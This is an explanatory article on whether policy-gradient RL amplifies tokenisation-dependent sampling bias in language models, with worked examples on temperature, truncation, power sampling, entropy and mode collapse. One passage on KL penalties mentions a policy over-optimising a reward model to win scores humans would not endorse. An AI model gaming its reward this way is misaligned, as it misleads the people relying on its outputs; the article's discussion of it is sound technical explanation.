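# Does reinforcement learning amplify sampling biases in language models? Sharpening, entropy decrease and mode collapse in policy-gradient fine-tuning

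## How language models sample text and how reinforcement learning changes them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a large language model (LLM) on its own output. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the training algorithm makes the better-rated answers more probable. Developers use RL to make models follow instructions and solve problems, but the models often write less varied text afterwards. One possible cause came up in the comments on a forum post about tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens (words or pieces of words, which a model emits one at a time). In the post, *shorter tokens are more likely*, Long (2025) argued that common settings for generating text favour some outputs merely because of where the splits fall. Long added in the comments that the problem gets worse when a model has to learn from its own predictions, and a reader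 then asked, "So, most LLM RL training would be expected to exacerbate this issue?"

One commenter replied that, to first order, reinforcement learning would not amplify the bias that comes from tokenisation if the algorithm samples its training text from the model at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. The commenter reasoned that the standard algorithms approximate an update defined over complete outputs, which does not depend on how those outputs are split into tokens. On this view, the loss of variety has other causes, such as unequal rewards and sampling noise. The commenter also named a couple of smaller, indirect effects, for instance that tokenisation can influence which outputs training explores. Nobody in the thread trained a model to test this claim.

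### Sampling one token at a time

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "milk", with logits 1.609, 1.099 and 0.693. The exponentials are 5, 3 and 2, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next position, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

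Before sampling, the program divides every logit zᵢ by the temperature T and then applies softmax, so token i gets the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). At T = 1, the division changes nothing. At T = 0.5, the logits double, which squares the exponentials to 25, 9 and 4, and the probability of "tea" rises from 0.5 to 25/38, or about 0.66. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, the program picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

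Truncation removes the least likely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p and rescales their probabilities in the same way.

| Setting | tea | coffee | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
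| T = 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| T = 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| top-p with p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The last two rows agree only because of the numbers in this example. If the model had given "tea" a probability of 0.9, top-p at 0.75 would have kept only "tea", while top-k with k = 2 would still have kept two tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p because the number of reasonable next words varies between positions, so a fixed k is too small at some and too large at others. The paper also explains why truncation is useful. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable in a given context but together have substantial probability, and the GPT-2 model tested in the paper produced incoherent text when it sampled from all of them.

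The probability of a complete output, from first token to stop, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it. For an output s made of tokens s₁ to sₙ,

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

If the model gives "tea" probability 0.5, then "please" 0.6, then the stop token 0.9, the complete output "tea please" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. Temperature and truncation rescale the probabilities separately at each step, so their total effect on p(s) depends on the number of steps and the alternative tokens at each one. For example, choosing among a, b and c in one draw can give different odds from choosing first between a and "b or c", and then between b and c, although the two procedures agree at T = 1 without truncation. Sampling-induced bias is the difference between the model's own distribution over complete outputs and the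 distribution produced by applying temperature or truncation token by token. Long showed this bias in a small model, where a forced cut after an initial "c", together with ordinary sampling settings, raised the share of words beginning with that letter from about 4% to 10%.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of outputs, called rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each rollout s a reward r(s). The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make a rollout more probable if its reward was above a reference value, called the baseline, and less probable if it was below.

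The usual baseline is the average reward for the prompt. Write J for the policy's expected reward, that is, the sum of p(s) × r(s) over all outputs. The advantage of an output is A = r − J. In practice nobody can sum over all outputs, so the average over the rollouts stands in for J. If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, the successful rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. The parameters θ then move in proportion to

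A(s) × ∇ log p(s),

averaged over the rollouts, where ∇ log p(s) is the direction in parameter space that makes s more probable. This average estimates the policy gradient, the direction that most steeply raises J. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the update breaks down into one push per token, and in the simpler algorithms every token of a rollout gets the same advantage.

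Subtracting a baseline from the reward matters a lot in practice. Without one, if all rewards lay between 9 and 10, training would raise the probability of every sampled rollout, good or bad. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value. With a baseline, the model also learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

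Two algorithms dominate the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several update steps on one batch of rollouts and multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO also clips this ratio, so that a token adds nothing further to the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. In language-model training, PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards and uses its predictions as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO's baseline is the average reward in a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and its standard form also divides the advantage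 by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The ratio in PPO is an importance weight that corrects for rollouts coming from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained. Training is on-policy when the two distributions are the same and off-policy when they differ. Even without a second update step, a developer can make training off-policy by sampling rollouts at a different temperature or with truncation. The forum reply assumed temperature 1 and no truncation, but real training runs do not always meet both conditions. For example, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, sampled training rollouts at temperature 1 but with top-p at 0.95, which truncates the distribution.

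### Where the reward comes from, and what holds the policy back

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the output of another model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then fitted a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matched the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. Such a model returns a real number for any text, and two acceptable answers will rarely get the same score. A score difference of 0.1 means that labellers would pick the higher-scoring answer only about 52.5% of the time, but the training algorithm is still given a different reward for each answer.

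Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the mathematics training of Yu and colleagues, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. All outputs with a correct final answer therefore earn the same reward, whatever their method or style, and even if their reasoning is faulty. Differences in reward cannot explain a loss of variety among these outputs.

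Many training set-ups also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty for a sampled output is β × [log p(s) − log p_ref(s)], where p_ref(s) is the reference model's probability for s and β sets the strength. It is called a KL penalty because the average of the bracketed term over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. If training has raised an output's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 units of reward. Probabilities stop shifting once further gains in reward no longer outweigh the added penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model, which means getting high scores for outputs that human judges would not endorse. An automatic checker is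 harder to exploit in this way, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course that many RLVR recipes now leave the penalty out. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement".

### Entropy, and three things that go by similar names

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed, or H = −Σ p log p. For the three drinks at T = 1, using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03. The maximum for three tokens is ln 3, or 1.10, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one is certain. At T = 0.5 the entropy drops to 0.85. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 2.8 tokens at T = 1 and 2.3 at T = 0.5.

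The same formula applies to next tokens and to complete outputs, but the results can differ widely. Training software usually logs the average entropy per token. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability at its first token, and that choice determines every later token. The entropy over complete outputs is ln 2, or 0.69, however long the answers are. The average per token is 0.069 if the answers are ten tokens long and 0.0069 if they are a hundred. Average token entropy can therefore fall because a model learns to write longer outputs, even if it can still produce all the same answers.

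Papers on this subject often use the terms sharpening, entropy decrease and mode collapse almost interchangeably, though a model can undergo one without another. Sharpening moves probability towards outputs that are already likely, highly rewarded, or both. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) defines it by likelihood alone, as a reweighting that raises the probability of outputs already likely under a reference model and lowers the probability of the rest. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), recent analyses suggest that the gains of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks closely resemble this kind of sharpening.

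Entropy decrease is a fall in a single measure, and researchers call it entropy collapse when entropy gets very low. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this collapse as probability over the vocabulary concentrating on a limited subset of tokens. This description doesn't establish whether the model can still give different answers, because it only concerns tokens.

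Mode collapse is the loss of distinct kinds of acceptable output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites studies of models converging on narrow styles or meanings when several responses are valid. Yu and colleagues defined a measure of mode collapse for mathematics. They discarded every output with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, grouped the rest by solution method, and exponentiated the entropy over methods to get an effective number of methods. They define collapse as a substantial fall in that number during training.

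A hypothetical example with one mathematics problem shows how these quantities can diverge. Before training, the model can produce two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry, and six different wrong ones.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong | Entropy over complete outputs | Effective number of correct methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60, over six outputs | 2.03 | 2.0 |
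| Errors removed, both methods kept | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10, over six outputs | 1.13 | 2.0 |
| Errors removed, geometry nearly lost | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10, over six outputs | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Algebra only, in ten equally likely wordings | 1.00 | about 0 | about 0 | 2.30 | 1.0 |

All three trained models have sharpened towards rewarded outputs. In the second row, entropy has nearly halved, but the model has lost nothing worth keeping. In the last row, geometry has disappeared from the model's outputs even though entropy is higher than at the start.

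Real training runs show why separate measurements are needed. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, with six RLVR algorithms. One algorithm, GTPO, drove average token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, under greedy decoding. Ranking the six algorithms by entropy gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy, though each configuration was run only once, so the exact order could easily change on a repeat. By contrast, the count of methods showed a consistent loss in breadth of correct solutions, in every trained model for which they could report it.

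## Why low-temperature sampling depends on how text is cut into tokens

Sampling at a temperature below 1 or with truncation can also make a model's outputs less varied, without any training. Much of this change is intentional, since people lower the temperature to get likely outputs more often. But part of it depends on where the tokeniser cuts the text.

Let q(s) be the probability of a complete output s when temperature or truncation is applied token by token. Sampling-induced bias is any difference between q(s) and p(s). Tokenisation contributes to this bias if switching between two ways of cutting the same text into tokens changes q(s) but leaves p(s) the same for every output.

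### Three equally likely outputs

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, a, b and c, each with probability 1/3. If each is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 1/9, and after rescaling they are all 1/3 again.

Now suppose the tokeniser splits b and c into two tokens each, with the same first token. That shared token has probability 2/3, and the token for a has 1/3. Squaring these gives 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5. The second step is an even choice between b and c, so the temperature doesn't change it. Sampling therefore produces a with probability 1/5 and b and c with probability 2/5 each, although the model assigns all three the same probability.

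| Setting | a, b, c as single tokens | b and c share a first token |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| T = 0.8 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.296, 0.352, 0.352 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.200, 0.400, 0.400 |
| T = 2 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.414, 0.293, 0.293 |
| Only the top token | three-way tie | a never appears, b and c tie |

At T = 1 the two tokenisations give the same probability because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Above T = 1 the bias reverses, and sharing a token lowers an output's probability.

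The effect also grows with the size of the group. Suppose n outputs share a first token and one other output, equally likely before the temperature is applied, has a first token to itself. Sampling at temperature T makes each member of the group n^(1/T − 1) times as likely as the lone output. At T = 0.8, that factor is only 1.19 for a group of two but 3.2 for a group of a hundred.

### Temperature applied to complete outputs

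The dependence on tokenisation disappears if temperature acts on complete outputs. Raise each p(s) to the power α = 1/T and rescale once, over all outputs:

π(s) = p(s)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(s′)^α.

Researchers call this the power distribution. Only p(s) enters the formula, so a, b and c keep their equal shares however the tokeniser cuts them. (If a text has several possible token sequences, p(s) has to be their sum.)

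*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof that the two kinds of temperature differ in general. The token-by-token version rescales at every step, dividing by Zₜ, the sum of all next-token probabilities at that step after raising each to the power α. Multiplying the steps together gives

q(s) = p(s)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The numerator is the same as in the power distribution, but the divisor now depends on the output. The two distributions are the same only if the product of the Zₜ is the same for every output. In the example with a shared token, the product is 5/9 for a, and 5/9 × 1/2 = 5/18 for b and c. The divisor for b and c is half the divisor for a, so each of them is twice as probable as a.

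For α above 1, Zₜ is large when the model is confident about the next token and small when it is unsure. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) write the logarithm of Zₜ as (1 − α) times the next token's Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy that, for α above 1, gives extra weight to the likelier options. Compared with the power distribution, token-by-token temperature therefore favours outputs that pass through many uncertain steps, such as the one after a token that can begin a hundred different words.

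*Reasoning with Sampling*, by Karan and Du, explains the same gap by looking at how each method weights the first token. The power distribution raises the probability of each output that starts with the token to the power α, then adds the results. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first, then raises the total to the power α. For the token shared by b and c, at α = 2, the power distribution gives a weight of 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and low-temperature sampling gives (1/3 + 1/3)² = 4/9. Adding first gives a larger weight whenever a token leads to more than one output.

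This does not require an unusual tokeniser. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a model with two tokens, x and y, whose answers are two tokens long. The model starts with x 60% of the time and almost always follows it with another x. It starts with y 40% of the time, and the second token is then equally likely to be x or y. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling starts with y in 30.8% of cases, while the power distribution does so in only 21.3%, because neither complete answer beginning with y is very probable.

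Raising the per-token temperature can lower the entropy of complete outputs, the opposite of what users expect. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature of a single choice raises its entropy, but they warn that this may not hold for language models. For example, suppose one first token has probability 0.9 and leads to a thousand equally likely endings, while its only rival has probability 0.1 and leads to one ending. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.75. The entropy of the first choice rises, but the model reaches the thousand endings less often, so the entropy over complete outputs falls from 6.54 to 5.74 nats.

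### What it costs to sample complete outputs

In the power distribution, Z sums over every text the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum, so samplers have to approximate the distribution. Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one sample and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and regenerates everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version according to the ratio of the two versions' p(s)^α, corrected for how likely the program is to propose each one. Z cancels in this ratio, so it never has to be computed. After ten proposals, the program moves on to the next block. Karan and Du estimate that this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation for answers of about 680 tokens, and the factor grows with length.

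Several later methods try to reduce the computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that picking positions at random wastes computation on tokens the model was already sure of, so they concentrate the proposals where next-token entropy is high. *Sharpen Without Search* trains a model to imitate the power distribution directly. Azizi and colleagues generate several candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α and weight each by the running product of its Zₜ, which cancels the divisor in the formula for q(s). When the weights become too uneven, their program duplicates candidates with large weights and drops those with small weights. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this method took 1.61 times as long as standard generation to answer MATH500 problems, while MCMC took 28.3 times as long.

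Power sampling attracted attention for its accuracy, and tokenisation was hardly discussed. Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The model solved 49.6% of the problems under ordinary sampling, 69.0% under token-by-token sampling at T = 0.25, 74.8% under power sampling with α = 4, and 78.5% after training with GRPO. On this test at least, the crude token-by-token version of sharpening achieved about three quarters of power sampling's gain.

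Later results were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the MCMC sampler with ordinary sampling at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The MCMC sampler added 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points on MATH-500 across three base models, but brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME competition problems. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it probably scores well under a rule based only on p(s).

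Top-k and top-p truncation also rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens at every step, which favours outputs that pass through steps where truncation removed a lot of probability. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built versions that remove the same tokens but rescale only once, over complete outputs. They give an example in which rescaling at each step reverses the ranking of two strings, and prove that for some models the divergence between the two versions grows in proportion to the maximum text length. They then generated text with four Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and scored its similarity to human writing. The whole-output version did worse in most settings. Rescaling at every step gave longer and less repetitive text, and the researchers concluded that the distortion is part of why these methods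 work.

Their version of truncation also depends partly on tokenisation, because it rescales complete outputs but still applies the exclusion rule token by token. In the a/b/c example, keeping only the top token removes *a*, however the program rescales the outputs afterwards.

### Long's experiments

To test whether the bias appears in a trained model, Long trained two models with the GPT-2 architecture for 21,000 iterations on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The control model had a conventional tokeniser. The test model's tokeniser was the same except that it always split off an initial "c", so that "cat" became "c" and "at". Long then sampled 1,000 texts of 200 characters from each model at each setting and counted the first letters of the words.

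At T = 1 without truncation, the share of words starting with "c" was the same in both models to the nearest percentage point. With top-k at 200 and T still at 1, the test model's share was 3 points higher than the control's. When Long also lowered T to 0.8, the gap grew to 6 points, which is the rise from about 4% to 10%. The shares of the other common initial letters differed by at most one point. Truncation alone therefore produced about half of the 6-point gap, plausibly because "c" as a single token is nearly always among the top 200, while a rare word with its own token often isn't.

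The a/b/c example predicts this pattern, and the lack of a gap at T = 1 is as informative as the gap at 0.8. Still, Long trained only one model per tokeniser and split off only one letter.

Long also tested more letters in smaller runs on a Shakespeare corpus, training each model for around 1,000 iterations and generating 100 samples of 100 tokens, always with top-k at 200. One commenter repeated the "c" run with 1,500 iterations and tried a different training loss, α-ReLU. Language models normally train with cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the token that comes next. The α-ReLU loss was meant to lower the probability of doubtful tokens so that they would be easier to filter out.

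| Run | Letter split off | Control | T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | c | 2% | 5% | 8% | 43% |
| Long | t | 15% | 18% | 28% | 53% |
| Long | w | about 0% | 8% | 13% | 31% |
| Commenter, cross-entropy | c | 3.1% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Commenter, α-ReLU, corrected | c | 3.4% | 4.7% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Commenter, α-ReLU, corrected, no truncation | c | 3.4% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 31.7% |

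In the corrected test, shown in the table, the new loss did worse than cross-entropy at low temperature. An earlier version of the test had applied temperature incorrectly to the α-ReLU model. In that version the new loss seemed to solve the problem, with the share of "c" words staying between 4% and 5% at every temperature, and the commenter suggested that people should perhaps train this way before noticing the mistake.

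The effect has the same direction in all of these runs, but the measurements of its size are unreliable. At T = 0.1, Long measured 43% for "c" and the commenter measured 7.3%, with the same loss and top-k. The commenter trained for longer, but sampling noise may explain more of the difference, because a model at T = 0.1 tends to repeat itself and a few repeated words can make up most of the count. The control figure of about 0% for "w" is also strange for a corpus full of "with", "will" and "what". Long gave only one control figure per letter, so the table doesn't show how much the control's share would have changed at lower temperatures.

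### Does the model itself depend on the tokeniser?

The a/b/c example assumes that p(s) stays the same when the tokenisation changes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for a model that has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and shows that it fails for real models.

Their method relies on how common tokenisers build a vocabulary. The algorithm adds pieces of text one by one, in order of a score such as frequency, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Pieces just before and just after the cutoff are very similar, except that only the first group got their own tokens, so a jump in the model's probabilities at the cutoff measures the effect of having a token. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token received about 17 times as much probability as they would have if split in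 two. With 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7.

Here splitting a string makes it less likely, which is the opposite of the low-temperature effect in Long's experiments, where splitting off the "c" made words with that letter more common. The two results are compatible because Lesci and colleagues measured an error in the learned p(s), which is present at T = 1, while Long measured what sampling adds to it. The strings Lesci and colleagues studied are also near the end of the vocabulary, where pieces are rare, so the error could easily be missed in a count of all words that start with "c". In production models, splitting a word could make it more or less likely overall.

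### Objections, and a measurement that would help

One commenter disputed the claim in Long's post that a short token has the combined probability of every word it could begin. A tokeniser normally has one standard way to cut a text, and training uses only that one. If "cat" has its own token, the model learns to predict that token, and none of its probability goes to "c".

This is correct for ordinary words. In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025) prove for two common kinds of tokeniser that non-standard token sequences have probability zero in an ideal model, and they observed very low probabilities in trained models. Long accepted the point and narrowed the claim to cases where the standard tokenisation itself splits words, such as those with prefixes like "un-" and "non-", or names too rare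 to have their own token. How much that matters depends on how often such words compete with single-token alternatives, which Long didn't measure.

The experimental change was also extreme. Splitting the "c" from every word that begins with it puts an enormous group of words behind one token, and by the formula above, the effect depends on group size. Another commenter expected token length to matter much less than other factors in realistic settings, and Long agreed that the change was large. But according to the post, whole words can play the same role when many phrases start with them. A larger vocabulary wouldn't remove that version of the bias.

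Long also conjectured that the bias helps explain why AI systems favour the same words and a similar style. No one in the thread tested this, and one commenter thought later training was the more likely cause.

Researchers could test the effect of tokenisation directly without training a model. They would use an open-weight model with its own tokeniser and prompts where the next word comes from a list short enough to enumerate, such as surnames. Multiplying the token probabilities, including that of whatever marks the end of the name, gives each name's probability p(s). They could then compute two distributions at T = 0.8, one applying temperature to each token and the other applying it to whole names. Any excess probability in the first distribution for names that share an opening token would be due to the tokeniser, with no sampling noise. Repeating the comparison with typical top-k or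 top-p settings would add the effect of truncation.

For running text, where the alternatives can't all be listed, the conversion method of Phan and colleagues allows another test. It turns a trained model into one that generates single bytes (roughly, characters) and has the same distribution over complete texts. Sampling both versions at T = 1 should give the same word frequencies, and any difference at T = 0.8 would come from tokenisation alone. Single bytes are much smaller units than production tokenisers use, so this difference would overstate the effect in practice. If it were still small for the words people associate with AI writing, the conjecture about style would have little support left.

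## The policy-gradient update over complete outputs, and what tokenisation can still change

Temperature and truncation depend on the tokeniser because they rescale probabilities at every step. The simplest form of reinforcement learning doesn't do this rescaling. Its update can be written in terms of complete outputs alone, and the forum reply's claim that training doesn't amplify the bias depends on this.

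### Deriving the update

The expected reward for a prompt is

J = Σ p(s) r(s).

The rewards are fixed numbers, so only p(s) changes with the parameters θ, and the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(s) ∇p(s).

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p(s) = ∇p(s) / p(s), so p(s) ∇log p(s) can replace ∇p(s):

∇J = Σ p(s) r(s) ∇log p(s) = E[r(s) ∇log p(s)].

Because each term in the sum is weighted by p(s), the sum is an average over outputs sampled from the model, so a batch of rollouts is enough to estimate ∇J. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, uses this estimate directly.

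Tokens come in only when the program computes log p(s) as a sum over them:

log p(s) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

The earlier output "tea please" had token probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, whose logarithms sum to −1.309. If "tea please" were a single token with probability 0.3, followed by the same stop token, the sum would still be −1.309. The gradient of the log-probability is also a sum over tokens, so REINFORCE makes the same update whether it treats the whole output as one action or each token as a separate action with reward r(s).

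The same identity shows why a baseline b leaves the expected update unchanged. The extra term is

E[b ∇log p(s)] = b Σ ∇p(s) = b ∇(Σ p(s)) = b ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. With b = J, the update becomes E[A(s) ∇log p(s)].

This proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output, but the average reward of a group of rollouts partly does, because it includes each rollout's own reward. Lambert describes a variant that compares each rollout only with the average of the others. For K rollouts, the resulting advantages are K/(K − 1) times those from the ordinary group average. Using the group average therefore shrinks the expected update, by a quarter with four rollouts, but doesn't change its direction.

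### The argument that tokenisation makes no difference

The forum reply implies that if two models with different tokenisers assign the same p(s) to every complete output, reinforcement learning should, to first order, change p(s) in the same way in both. This conclusion relies on the premises that J depends only on complete outputs, that the update follows J, and that the rollouts come from p itself.

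The first premise holds whenever the reward depends only on the text, but fails if the scoring rule counts tokens, for example to penalise long answers. A cap on tokens per rollout has a similar effect, because some answers that fit under the cap with one tokeniser will be cut off with another that splits text more finely.

The second premise is open to question. The gradient is the direction that raises J most per unit of distance in parameter space, and a language model's parameters produce logits for tokens. Changing the tokeniser therefore changes what those logits represent and what a step of a given length does.

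### Testing the second premise on three outputs

We can test this with an original example that uses outputs a, b and c from the previous section. Each output has probability 1/3. Output b has reward 1, and a and c have reward 0. So J = 1/3, and the advantages are +2/3 for b and −1/3 for both a and c.

Suppose first that each output is a single token with its own logit. Under softmax, the derivative of J with respect to the logit of output i is p(i) × A(i), which is −1/9, +2/9 and −1/9 for the three outputs. An ordinary gradient step changes the logits in these proportions. An output's log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all logits. That average is zero here, so the log-probabilities change at the same rates as the logits.

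Now let b and c share a first token, which has probability 2/3, followed by an even choice between them.

1. The expected reward is 0 after the token for a and 1/2 after the shared token. Their advantages over J are −1/3 and +1/6, and multiplying by their probabilities gives logit changes of −1/9 and +1/9.
2. The weighted average of these two changes is 1/3 × (−1/9) + 2/3 × 1/9 = 1/27. Subtracting it gives log-probability changes of −4/27 for a and +2/27 for the shared token.
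3. At the second step, b has an advantage of 1/2 over the average after the shared token, and c has −1/2. The model reaches each of them with probability 1/3, so their logits change by +1/6 and −1/6. The average change is zero.
4. Adding the two steps gives 2/27 + 1/6 = 13/54 for b and 2/27 − 1/6 = −5/54 for c.

| Initial rate of change of log-probability | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient, one logit per output | −0.111 | +0.222 | −0.111 |
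| Ordinary gradient, b and c share a first token | −0.148 | +0.241 | −0.093 |
| Natural gradient, either tokenisation | −0.333 | +0.667 | −0.333 |

The outputs a and c earn the same reward and start with the same probability, but c loses less probability than a when it shares a token with b. Rewarding b raises the probability of the shared token, which partly offsets c's loss at the second token. Tokenisation therefore changes the ordinary gradient step even though the objective J stays the same.

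The natural gradient in the last row removes the difference by measuring distance another way. It asks which change raises J most for a given KL divergence between the old and new distributions over complete outputs. If log p(s) changes by a small amount d(s), the divergence is about ½ Σ p(s) d(s)², and J rises by Σ p(s) A(s) d(s). For a fixed divergence, the rise is greatest when d(s) is proportional to A(s). Tokens appear nowhere in this calculation. Working through the tokens gives the same answer: the shared token gains 1/6, and the second step adds 1/2 for b and −1/2 for c, for totals of 2/3 and −1/3. (The natural gradient takes larger steps here, but only the proportions matter, because the learning rate sets the overall size.)

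### Is this the same bias as at low temperature?

Unlike sampling-induced bias, the distortion in the middle row depends on the rewards. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling favours b and c over a whatever the rewards are. In the gradient step, if all three outputs earn the same reward, every advantage and the expected update are zero under both tokenisations. If only a earns a reward, the shared token hurts b and c. Each loses 0.148 instead of 0.111, while a gains 0.296 instead of 0.222. Tokenisation changes how far the effect of a reward spreads to related outputs, and the spread can help or hurt them.

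The distortion in this example is also temporary. Suppose training continues in very small steps, with only b rewarded. If each output has its own logit, a and c stay equal throughout. With the shared token, c's lead over a peaks at about 1.7 percentage points, when b's probability is roughly one half. When b reaches 90%, c has 5.1% and a has 4.9%.

Real networks don't match either version of the example, because they don't have a separate logit for every context. The same parameters produce the logits at every position and for every prompt, so making one word more likely in one sentence changes its probability in many others. For any network, a small gradient step changes log p(s) in proportion to

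Σ p(s′) A(s′) [∇log p(s) · ∇log p(s′)],

where the sum runs over all outputs s′ and the dot product measures how much the two outputs' gradients overlap. The rates in the table come from this formula. With one logit per output, the overlap between b and c is −1/3. With a shared first token, it is −5/18, so rewarding b hurts c less. In a large model, outputs can also overlap because they have similar meanings or styles. Such overlaps could easily be much larger than those from a shared token, but the tokeniser influences them too, since it determines the units from which the network learned its representations.

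The optimiser moves training a little further from ∇J. An exact natural gradient would need a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a large model. AdamW is the standard optimiser for GRPO training, according to *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026). It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore leaves the step unchanged, if there is no KL penalty and a small stabilising constant in the formula is negligible. AdamW also changes the direction of the step relative to ∇J, because it rescales each parameter separately.

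### One text, many token sequences

So far each output has had a single token sequence, but a vocabulary usually allows many sequences for the same text. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but its vocabulary allows 51 other ways to split the word. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the model gave the standard sequence 99.6% of the word's total probability. One exception is "tongueless", for which Gemma gave 47.4% to the standard sequence, "tong", "uel", "ess", and 51.8% to the more natural "tongue", "less".

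Non-standard sequences are more of a concern in long outputs. In *Canonical Autoregressive Generation*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) prove for common tokenisers that once a sequence departs from the standard tokenisation, no later token can make it standard again, so one departure is enough to make the whole output non-standard. When Geh and colleagues let models generate text without a prompt, the share of non-standard sequences grew with length, and most of the non-standard sequences contained code or languages other than English. Reinforcement learning often uses long rollouts, and many of them contain code.

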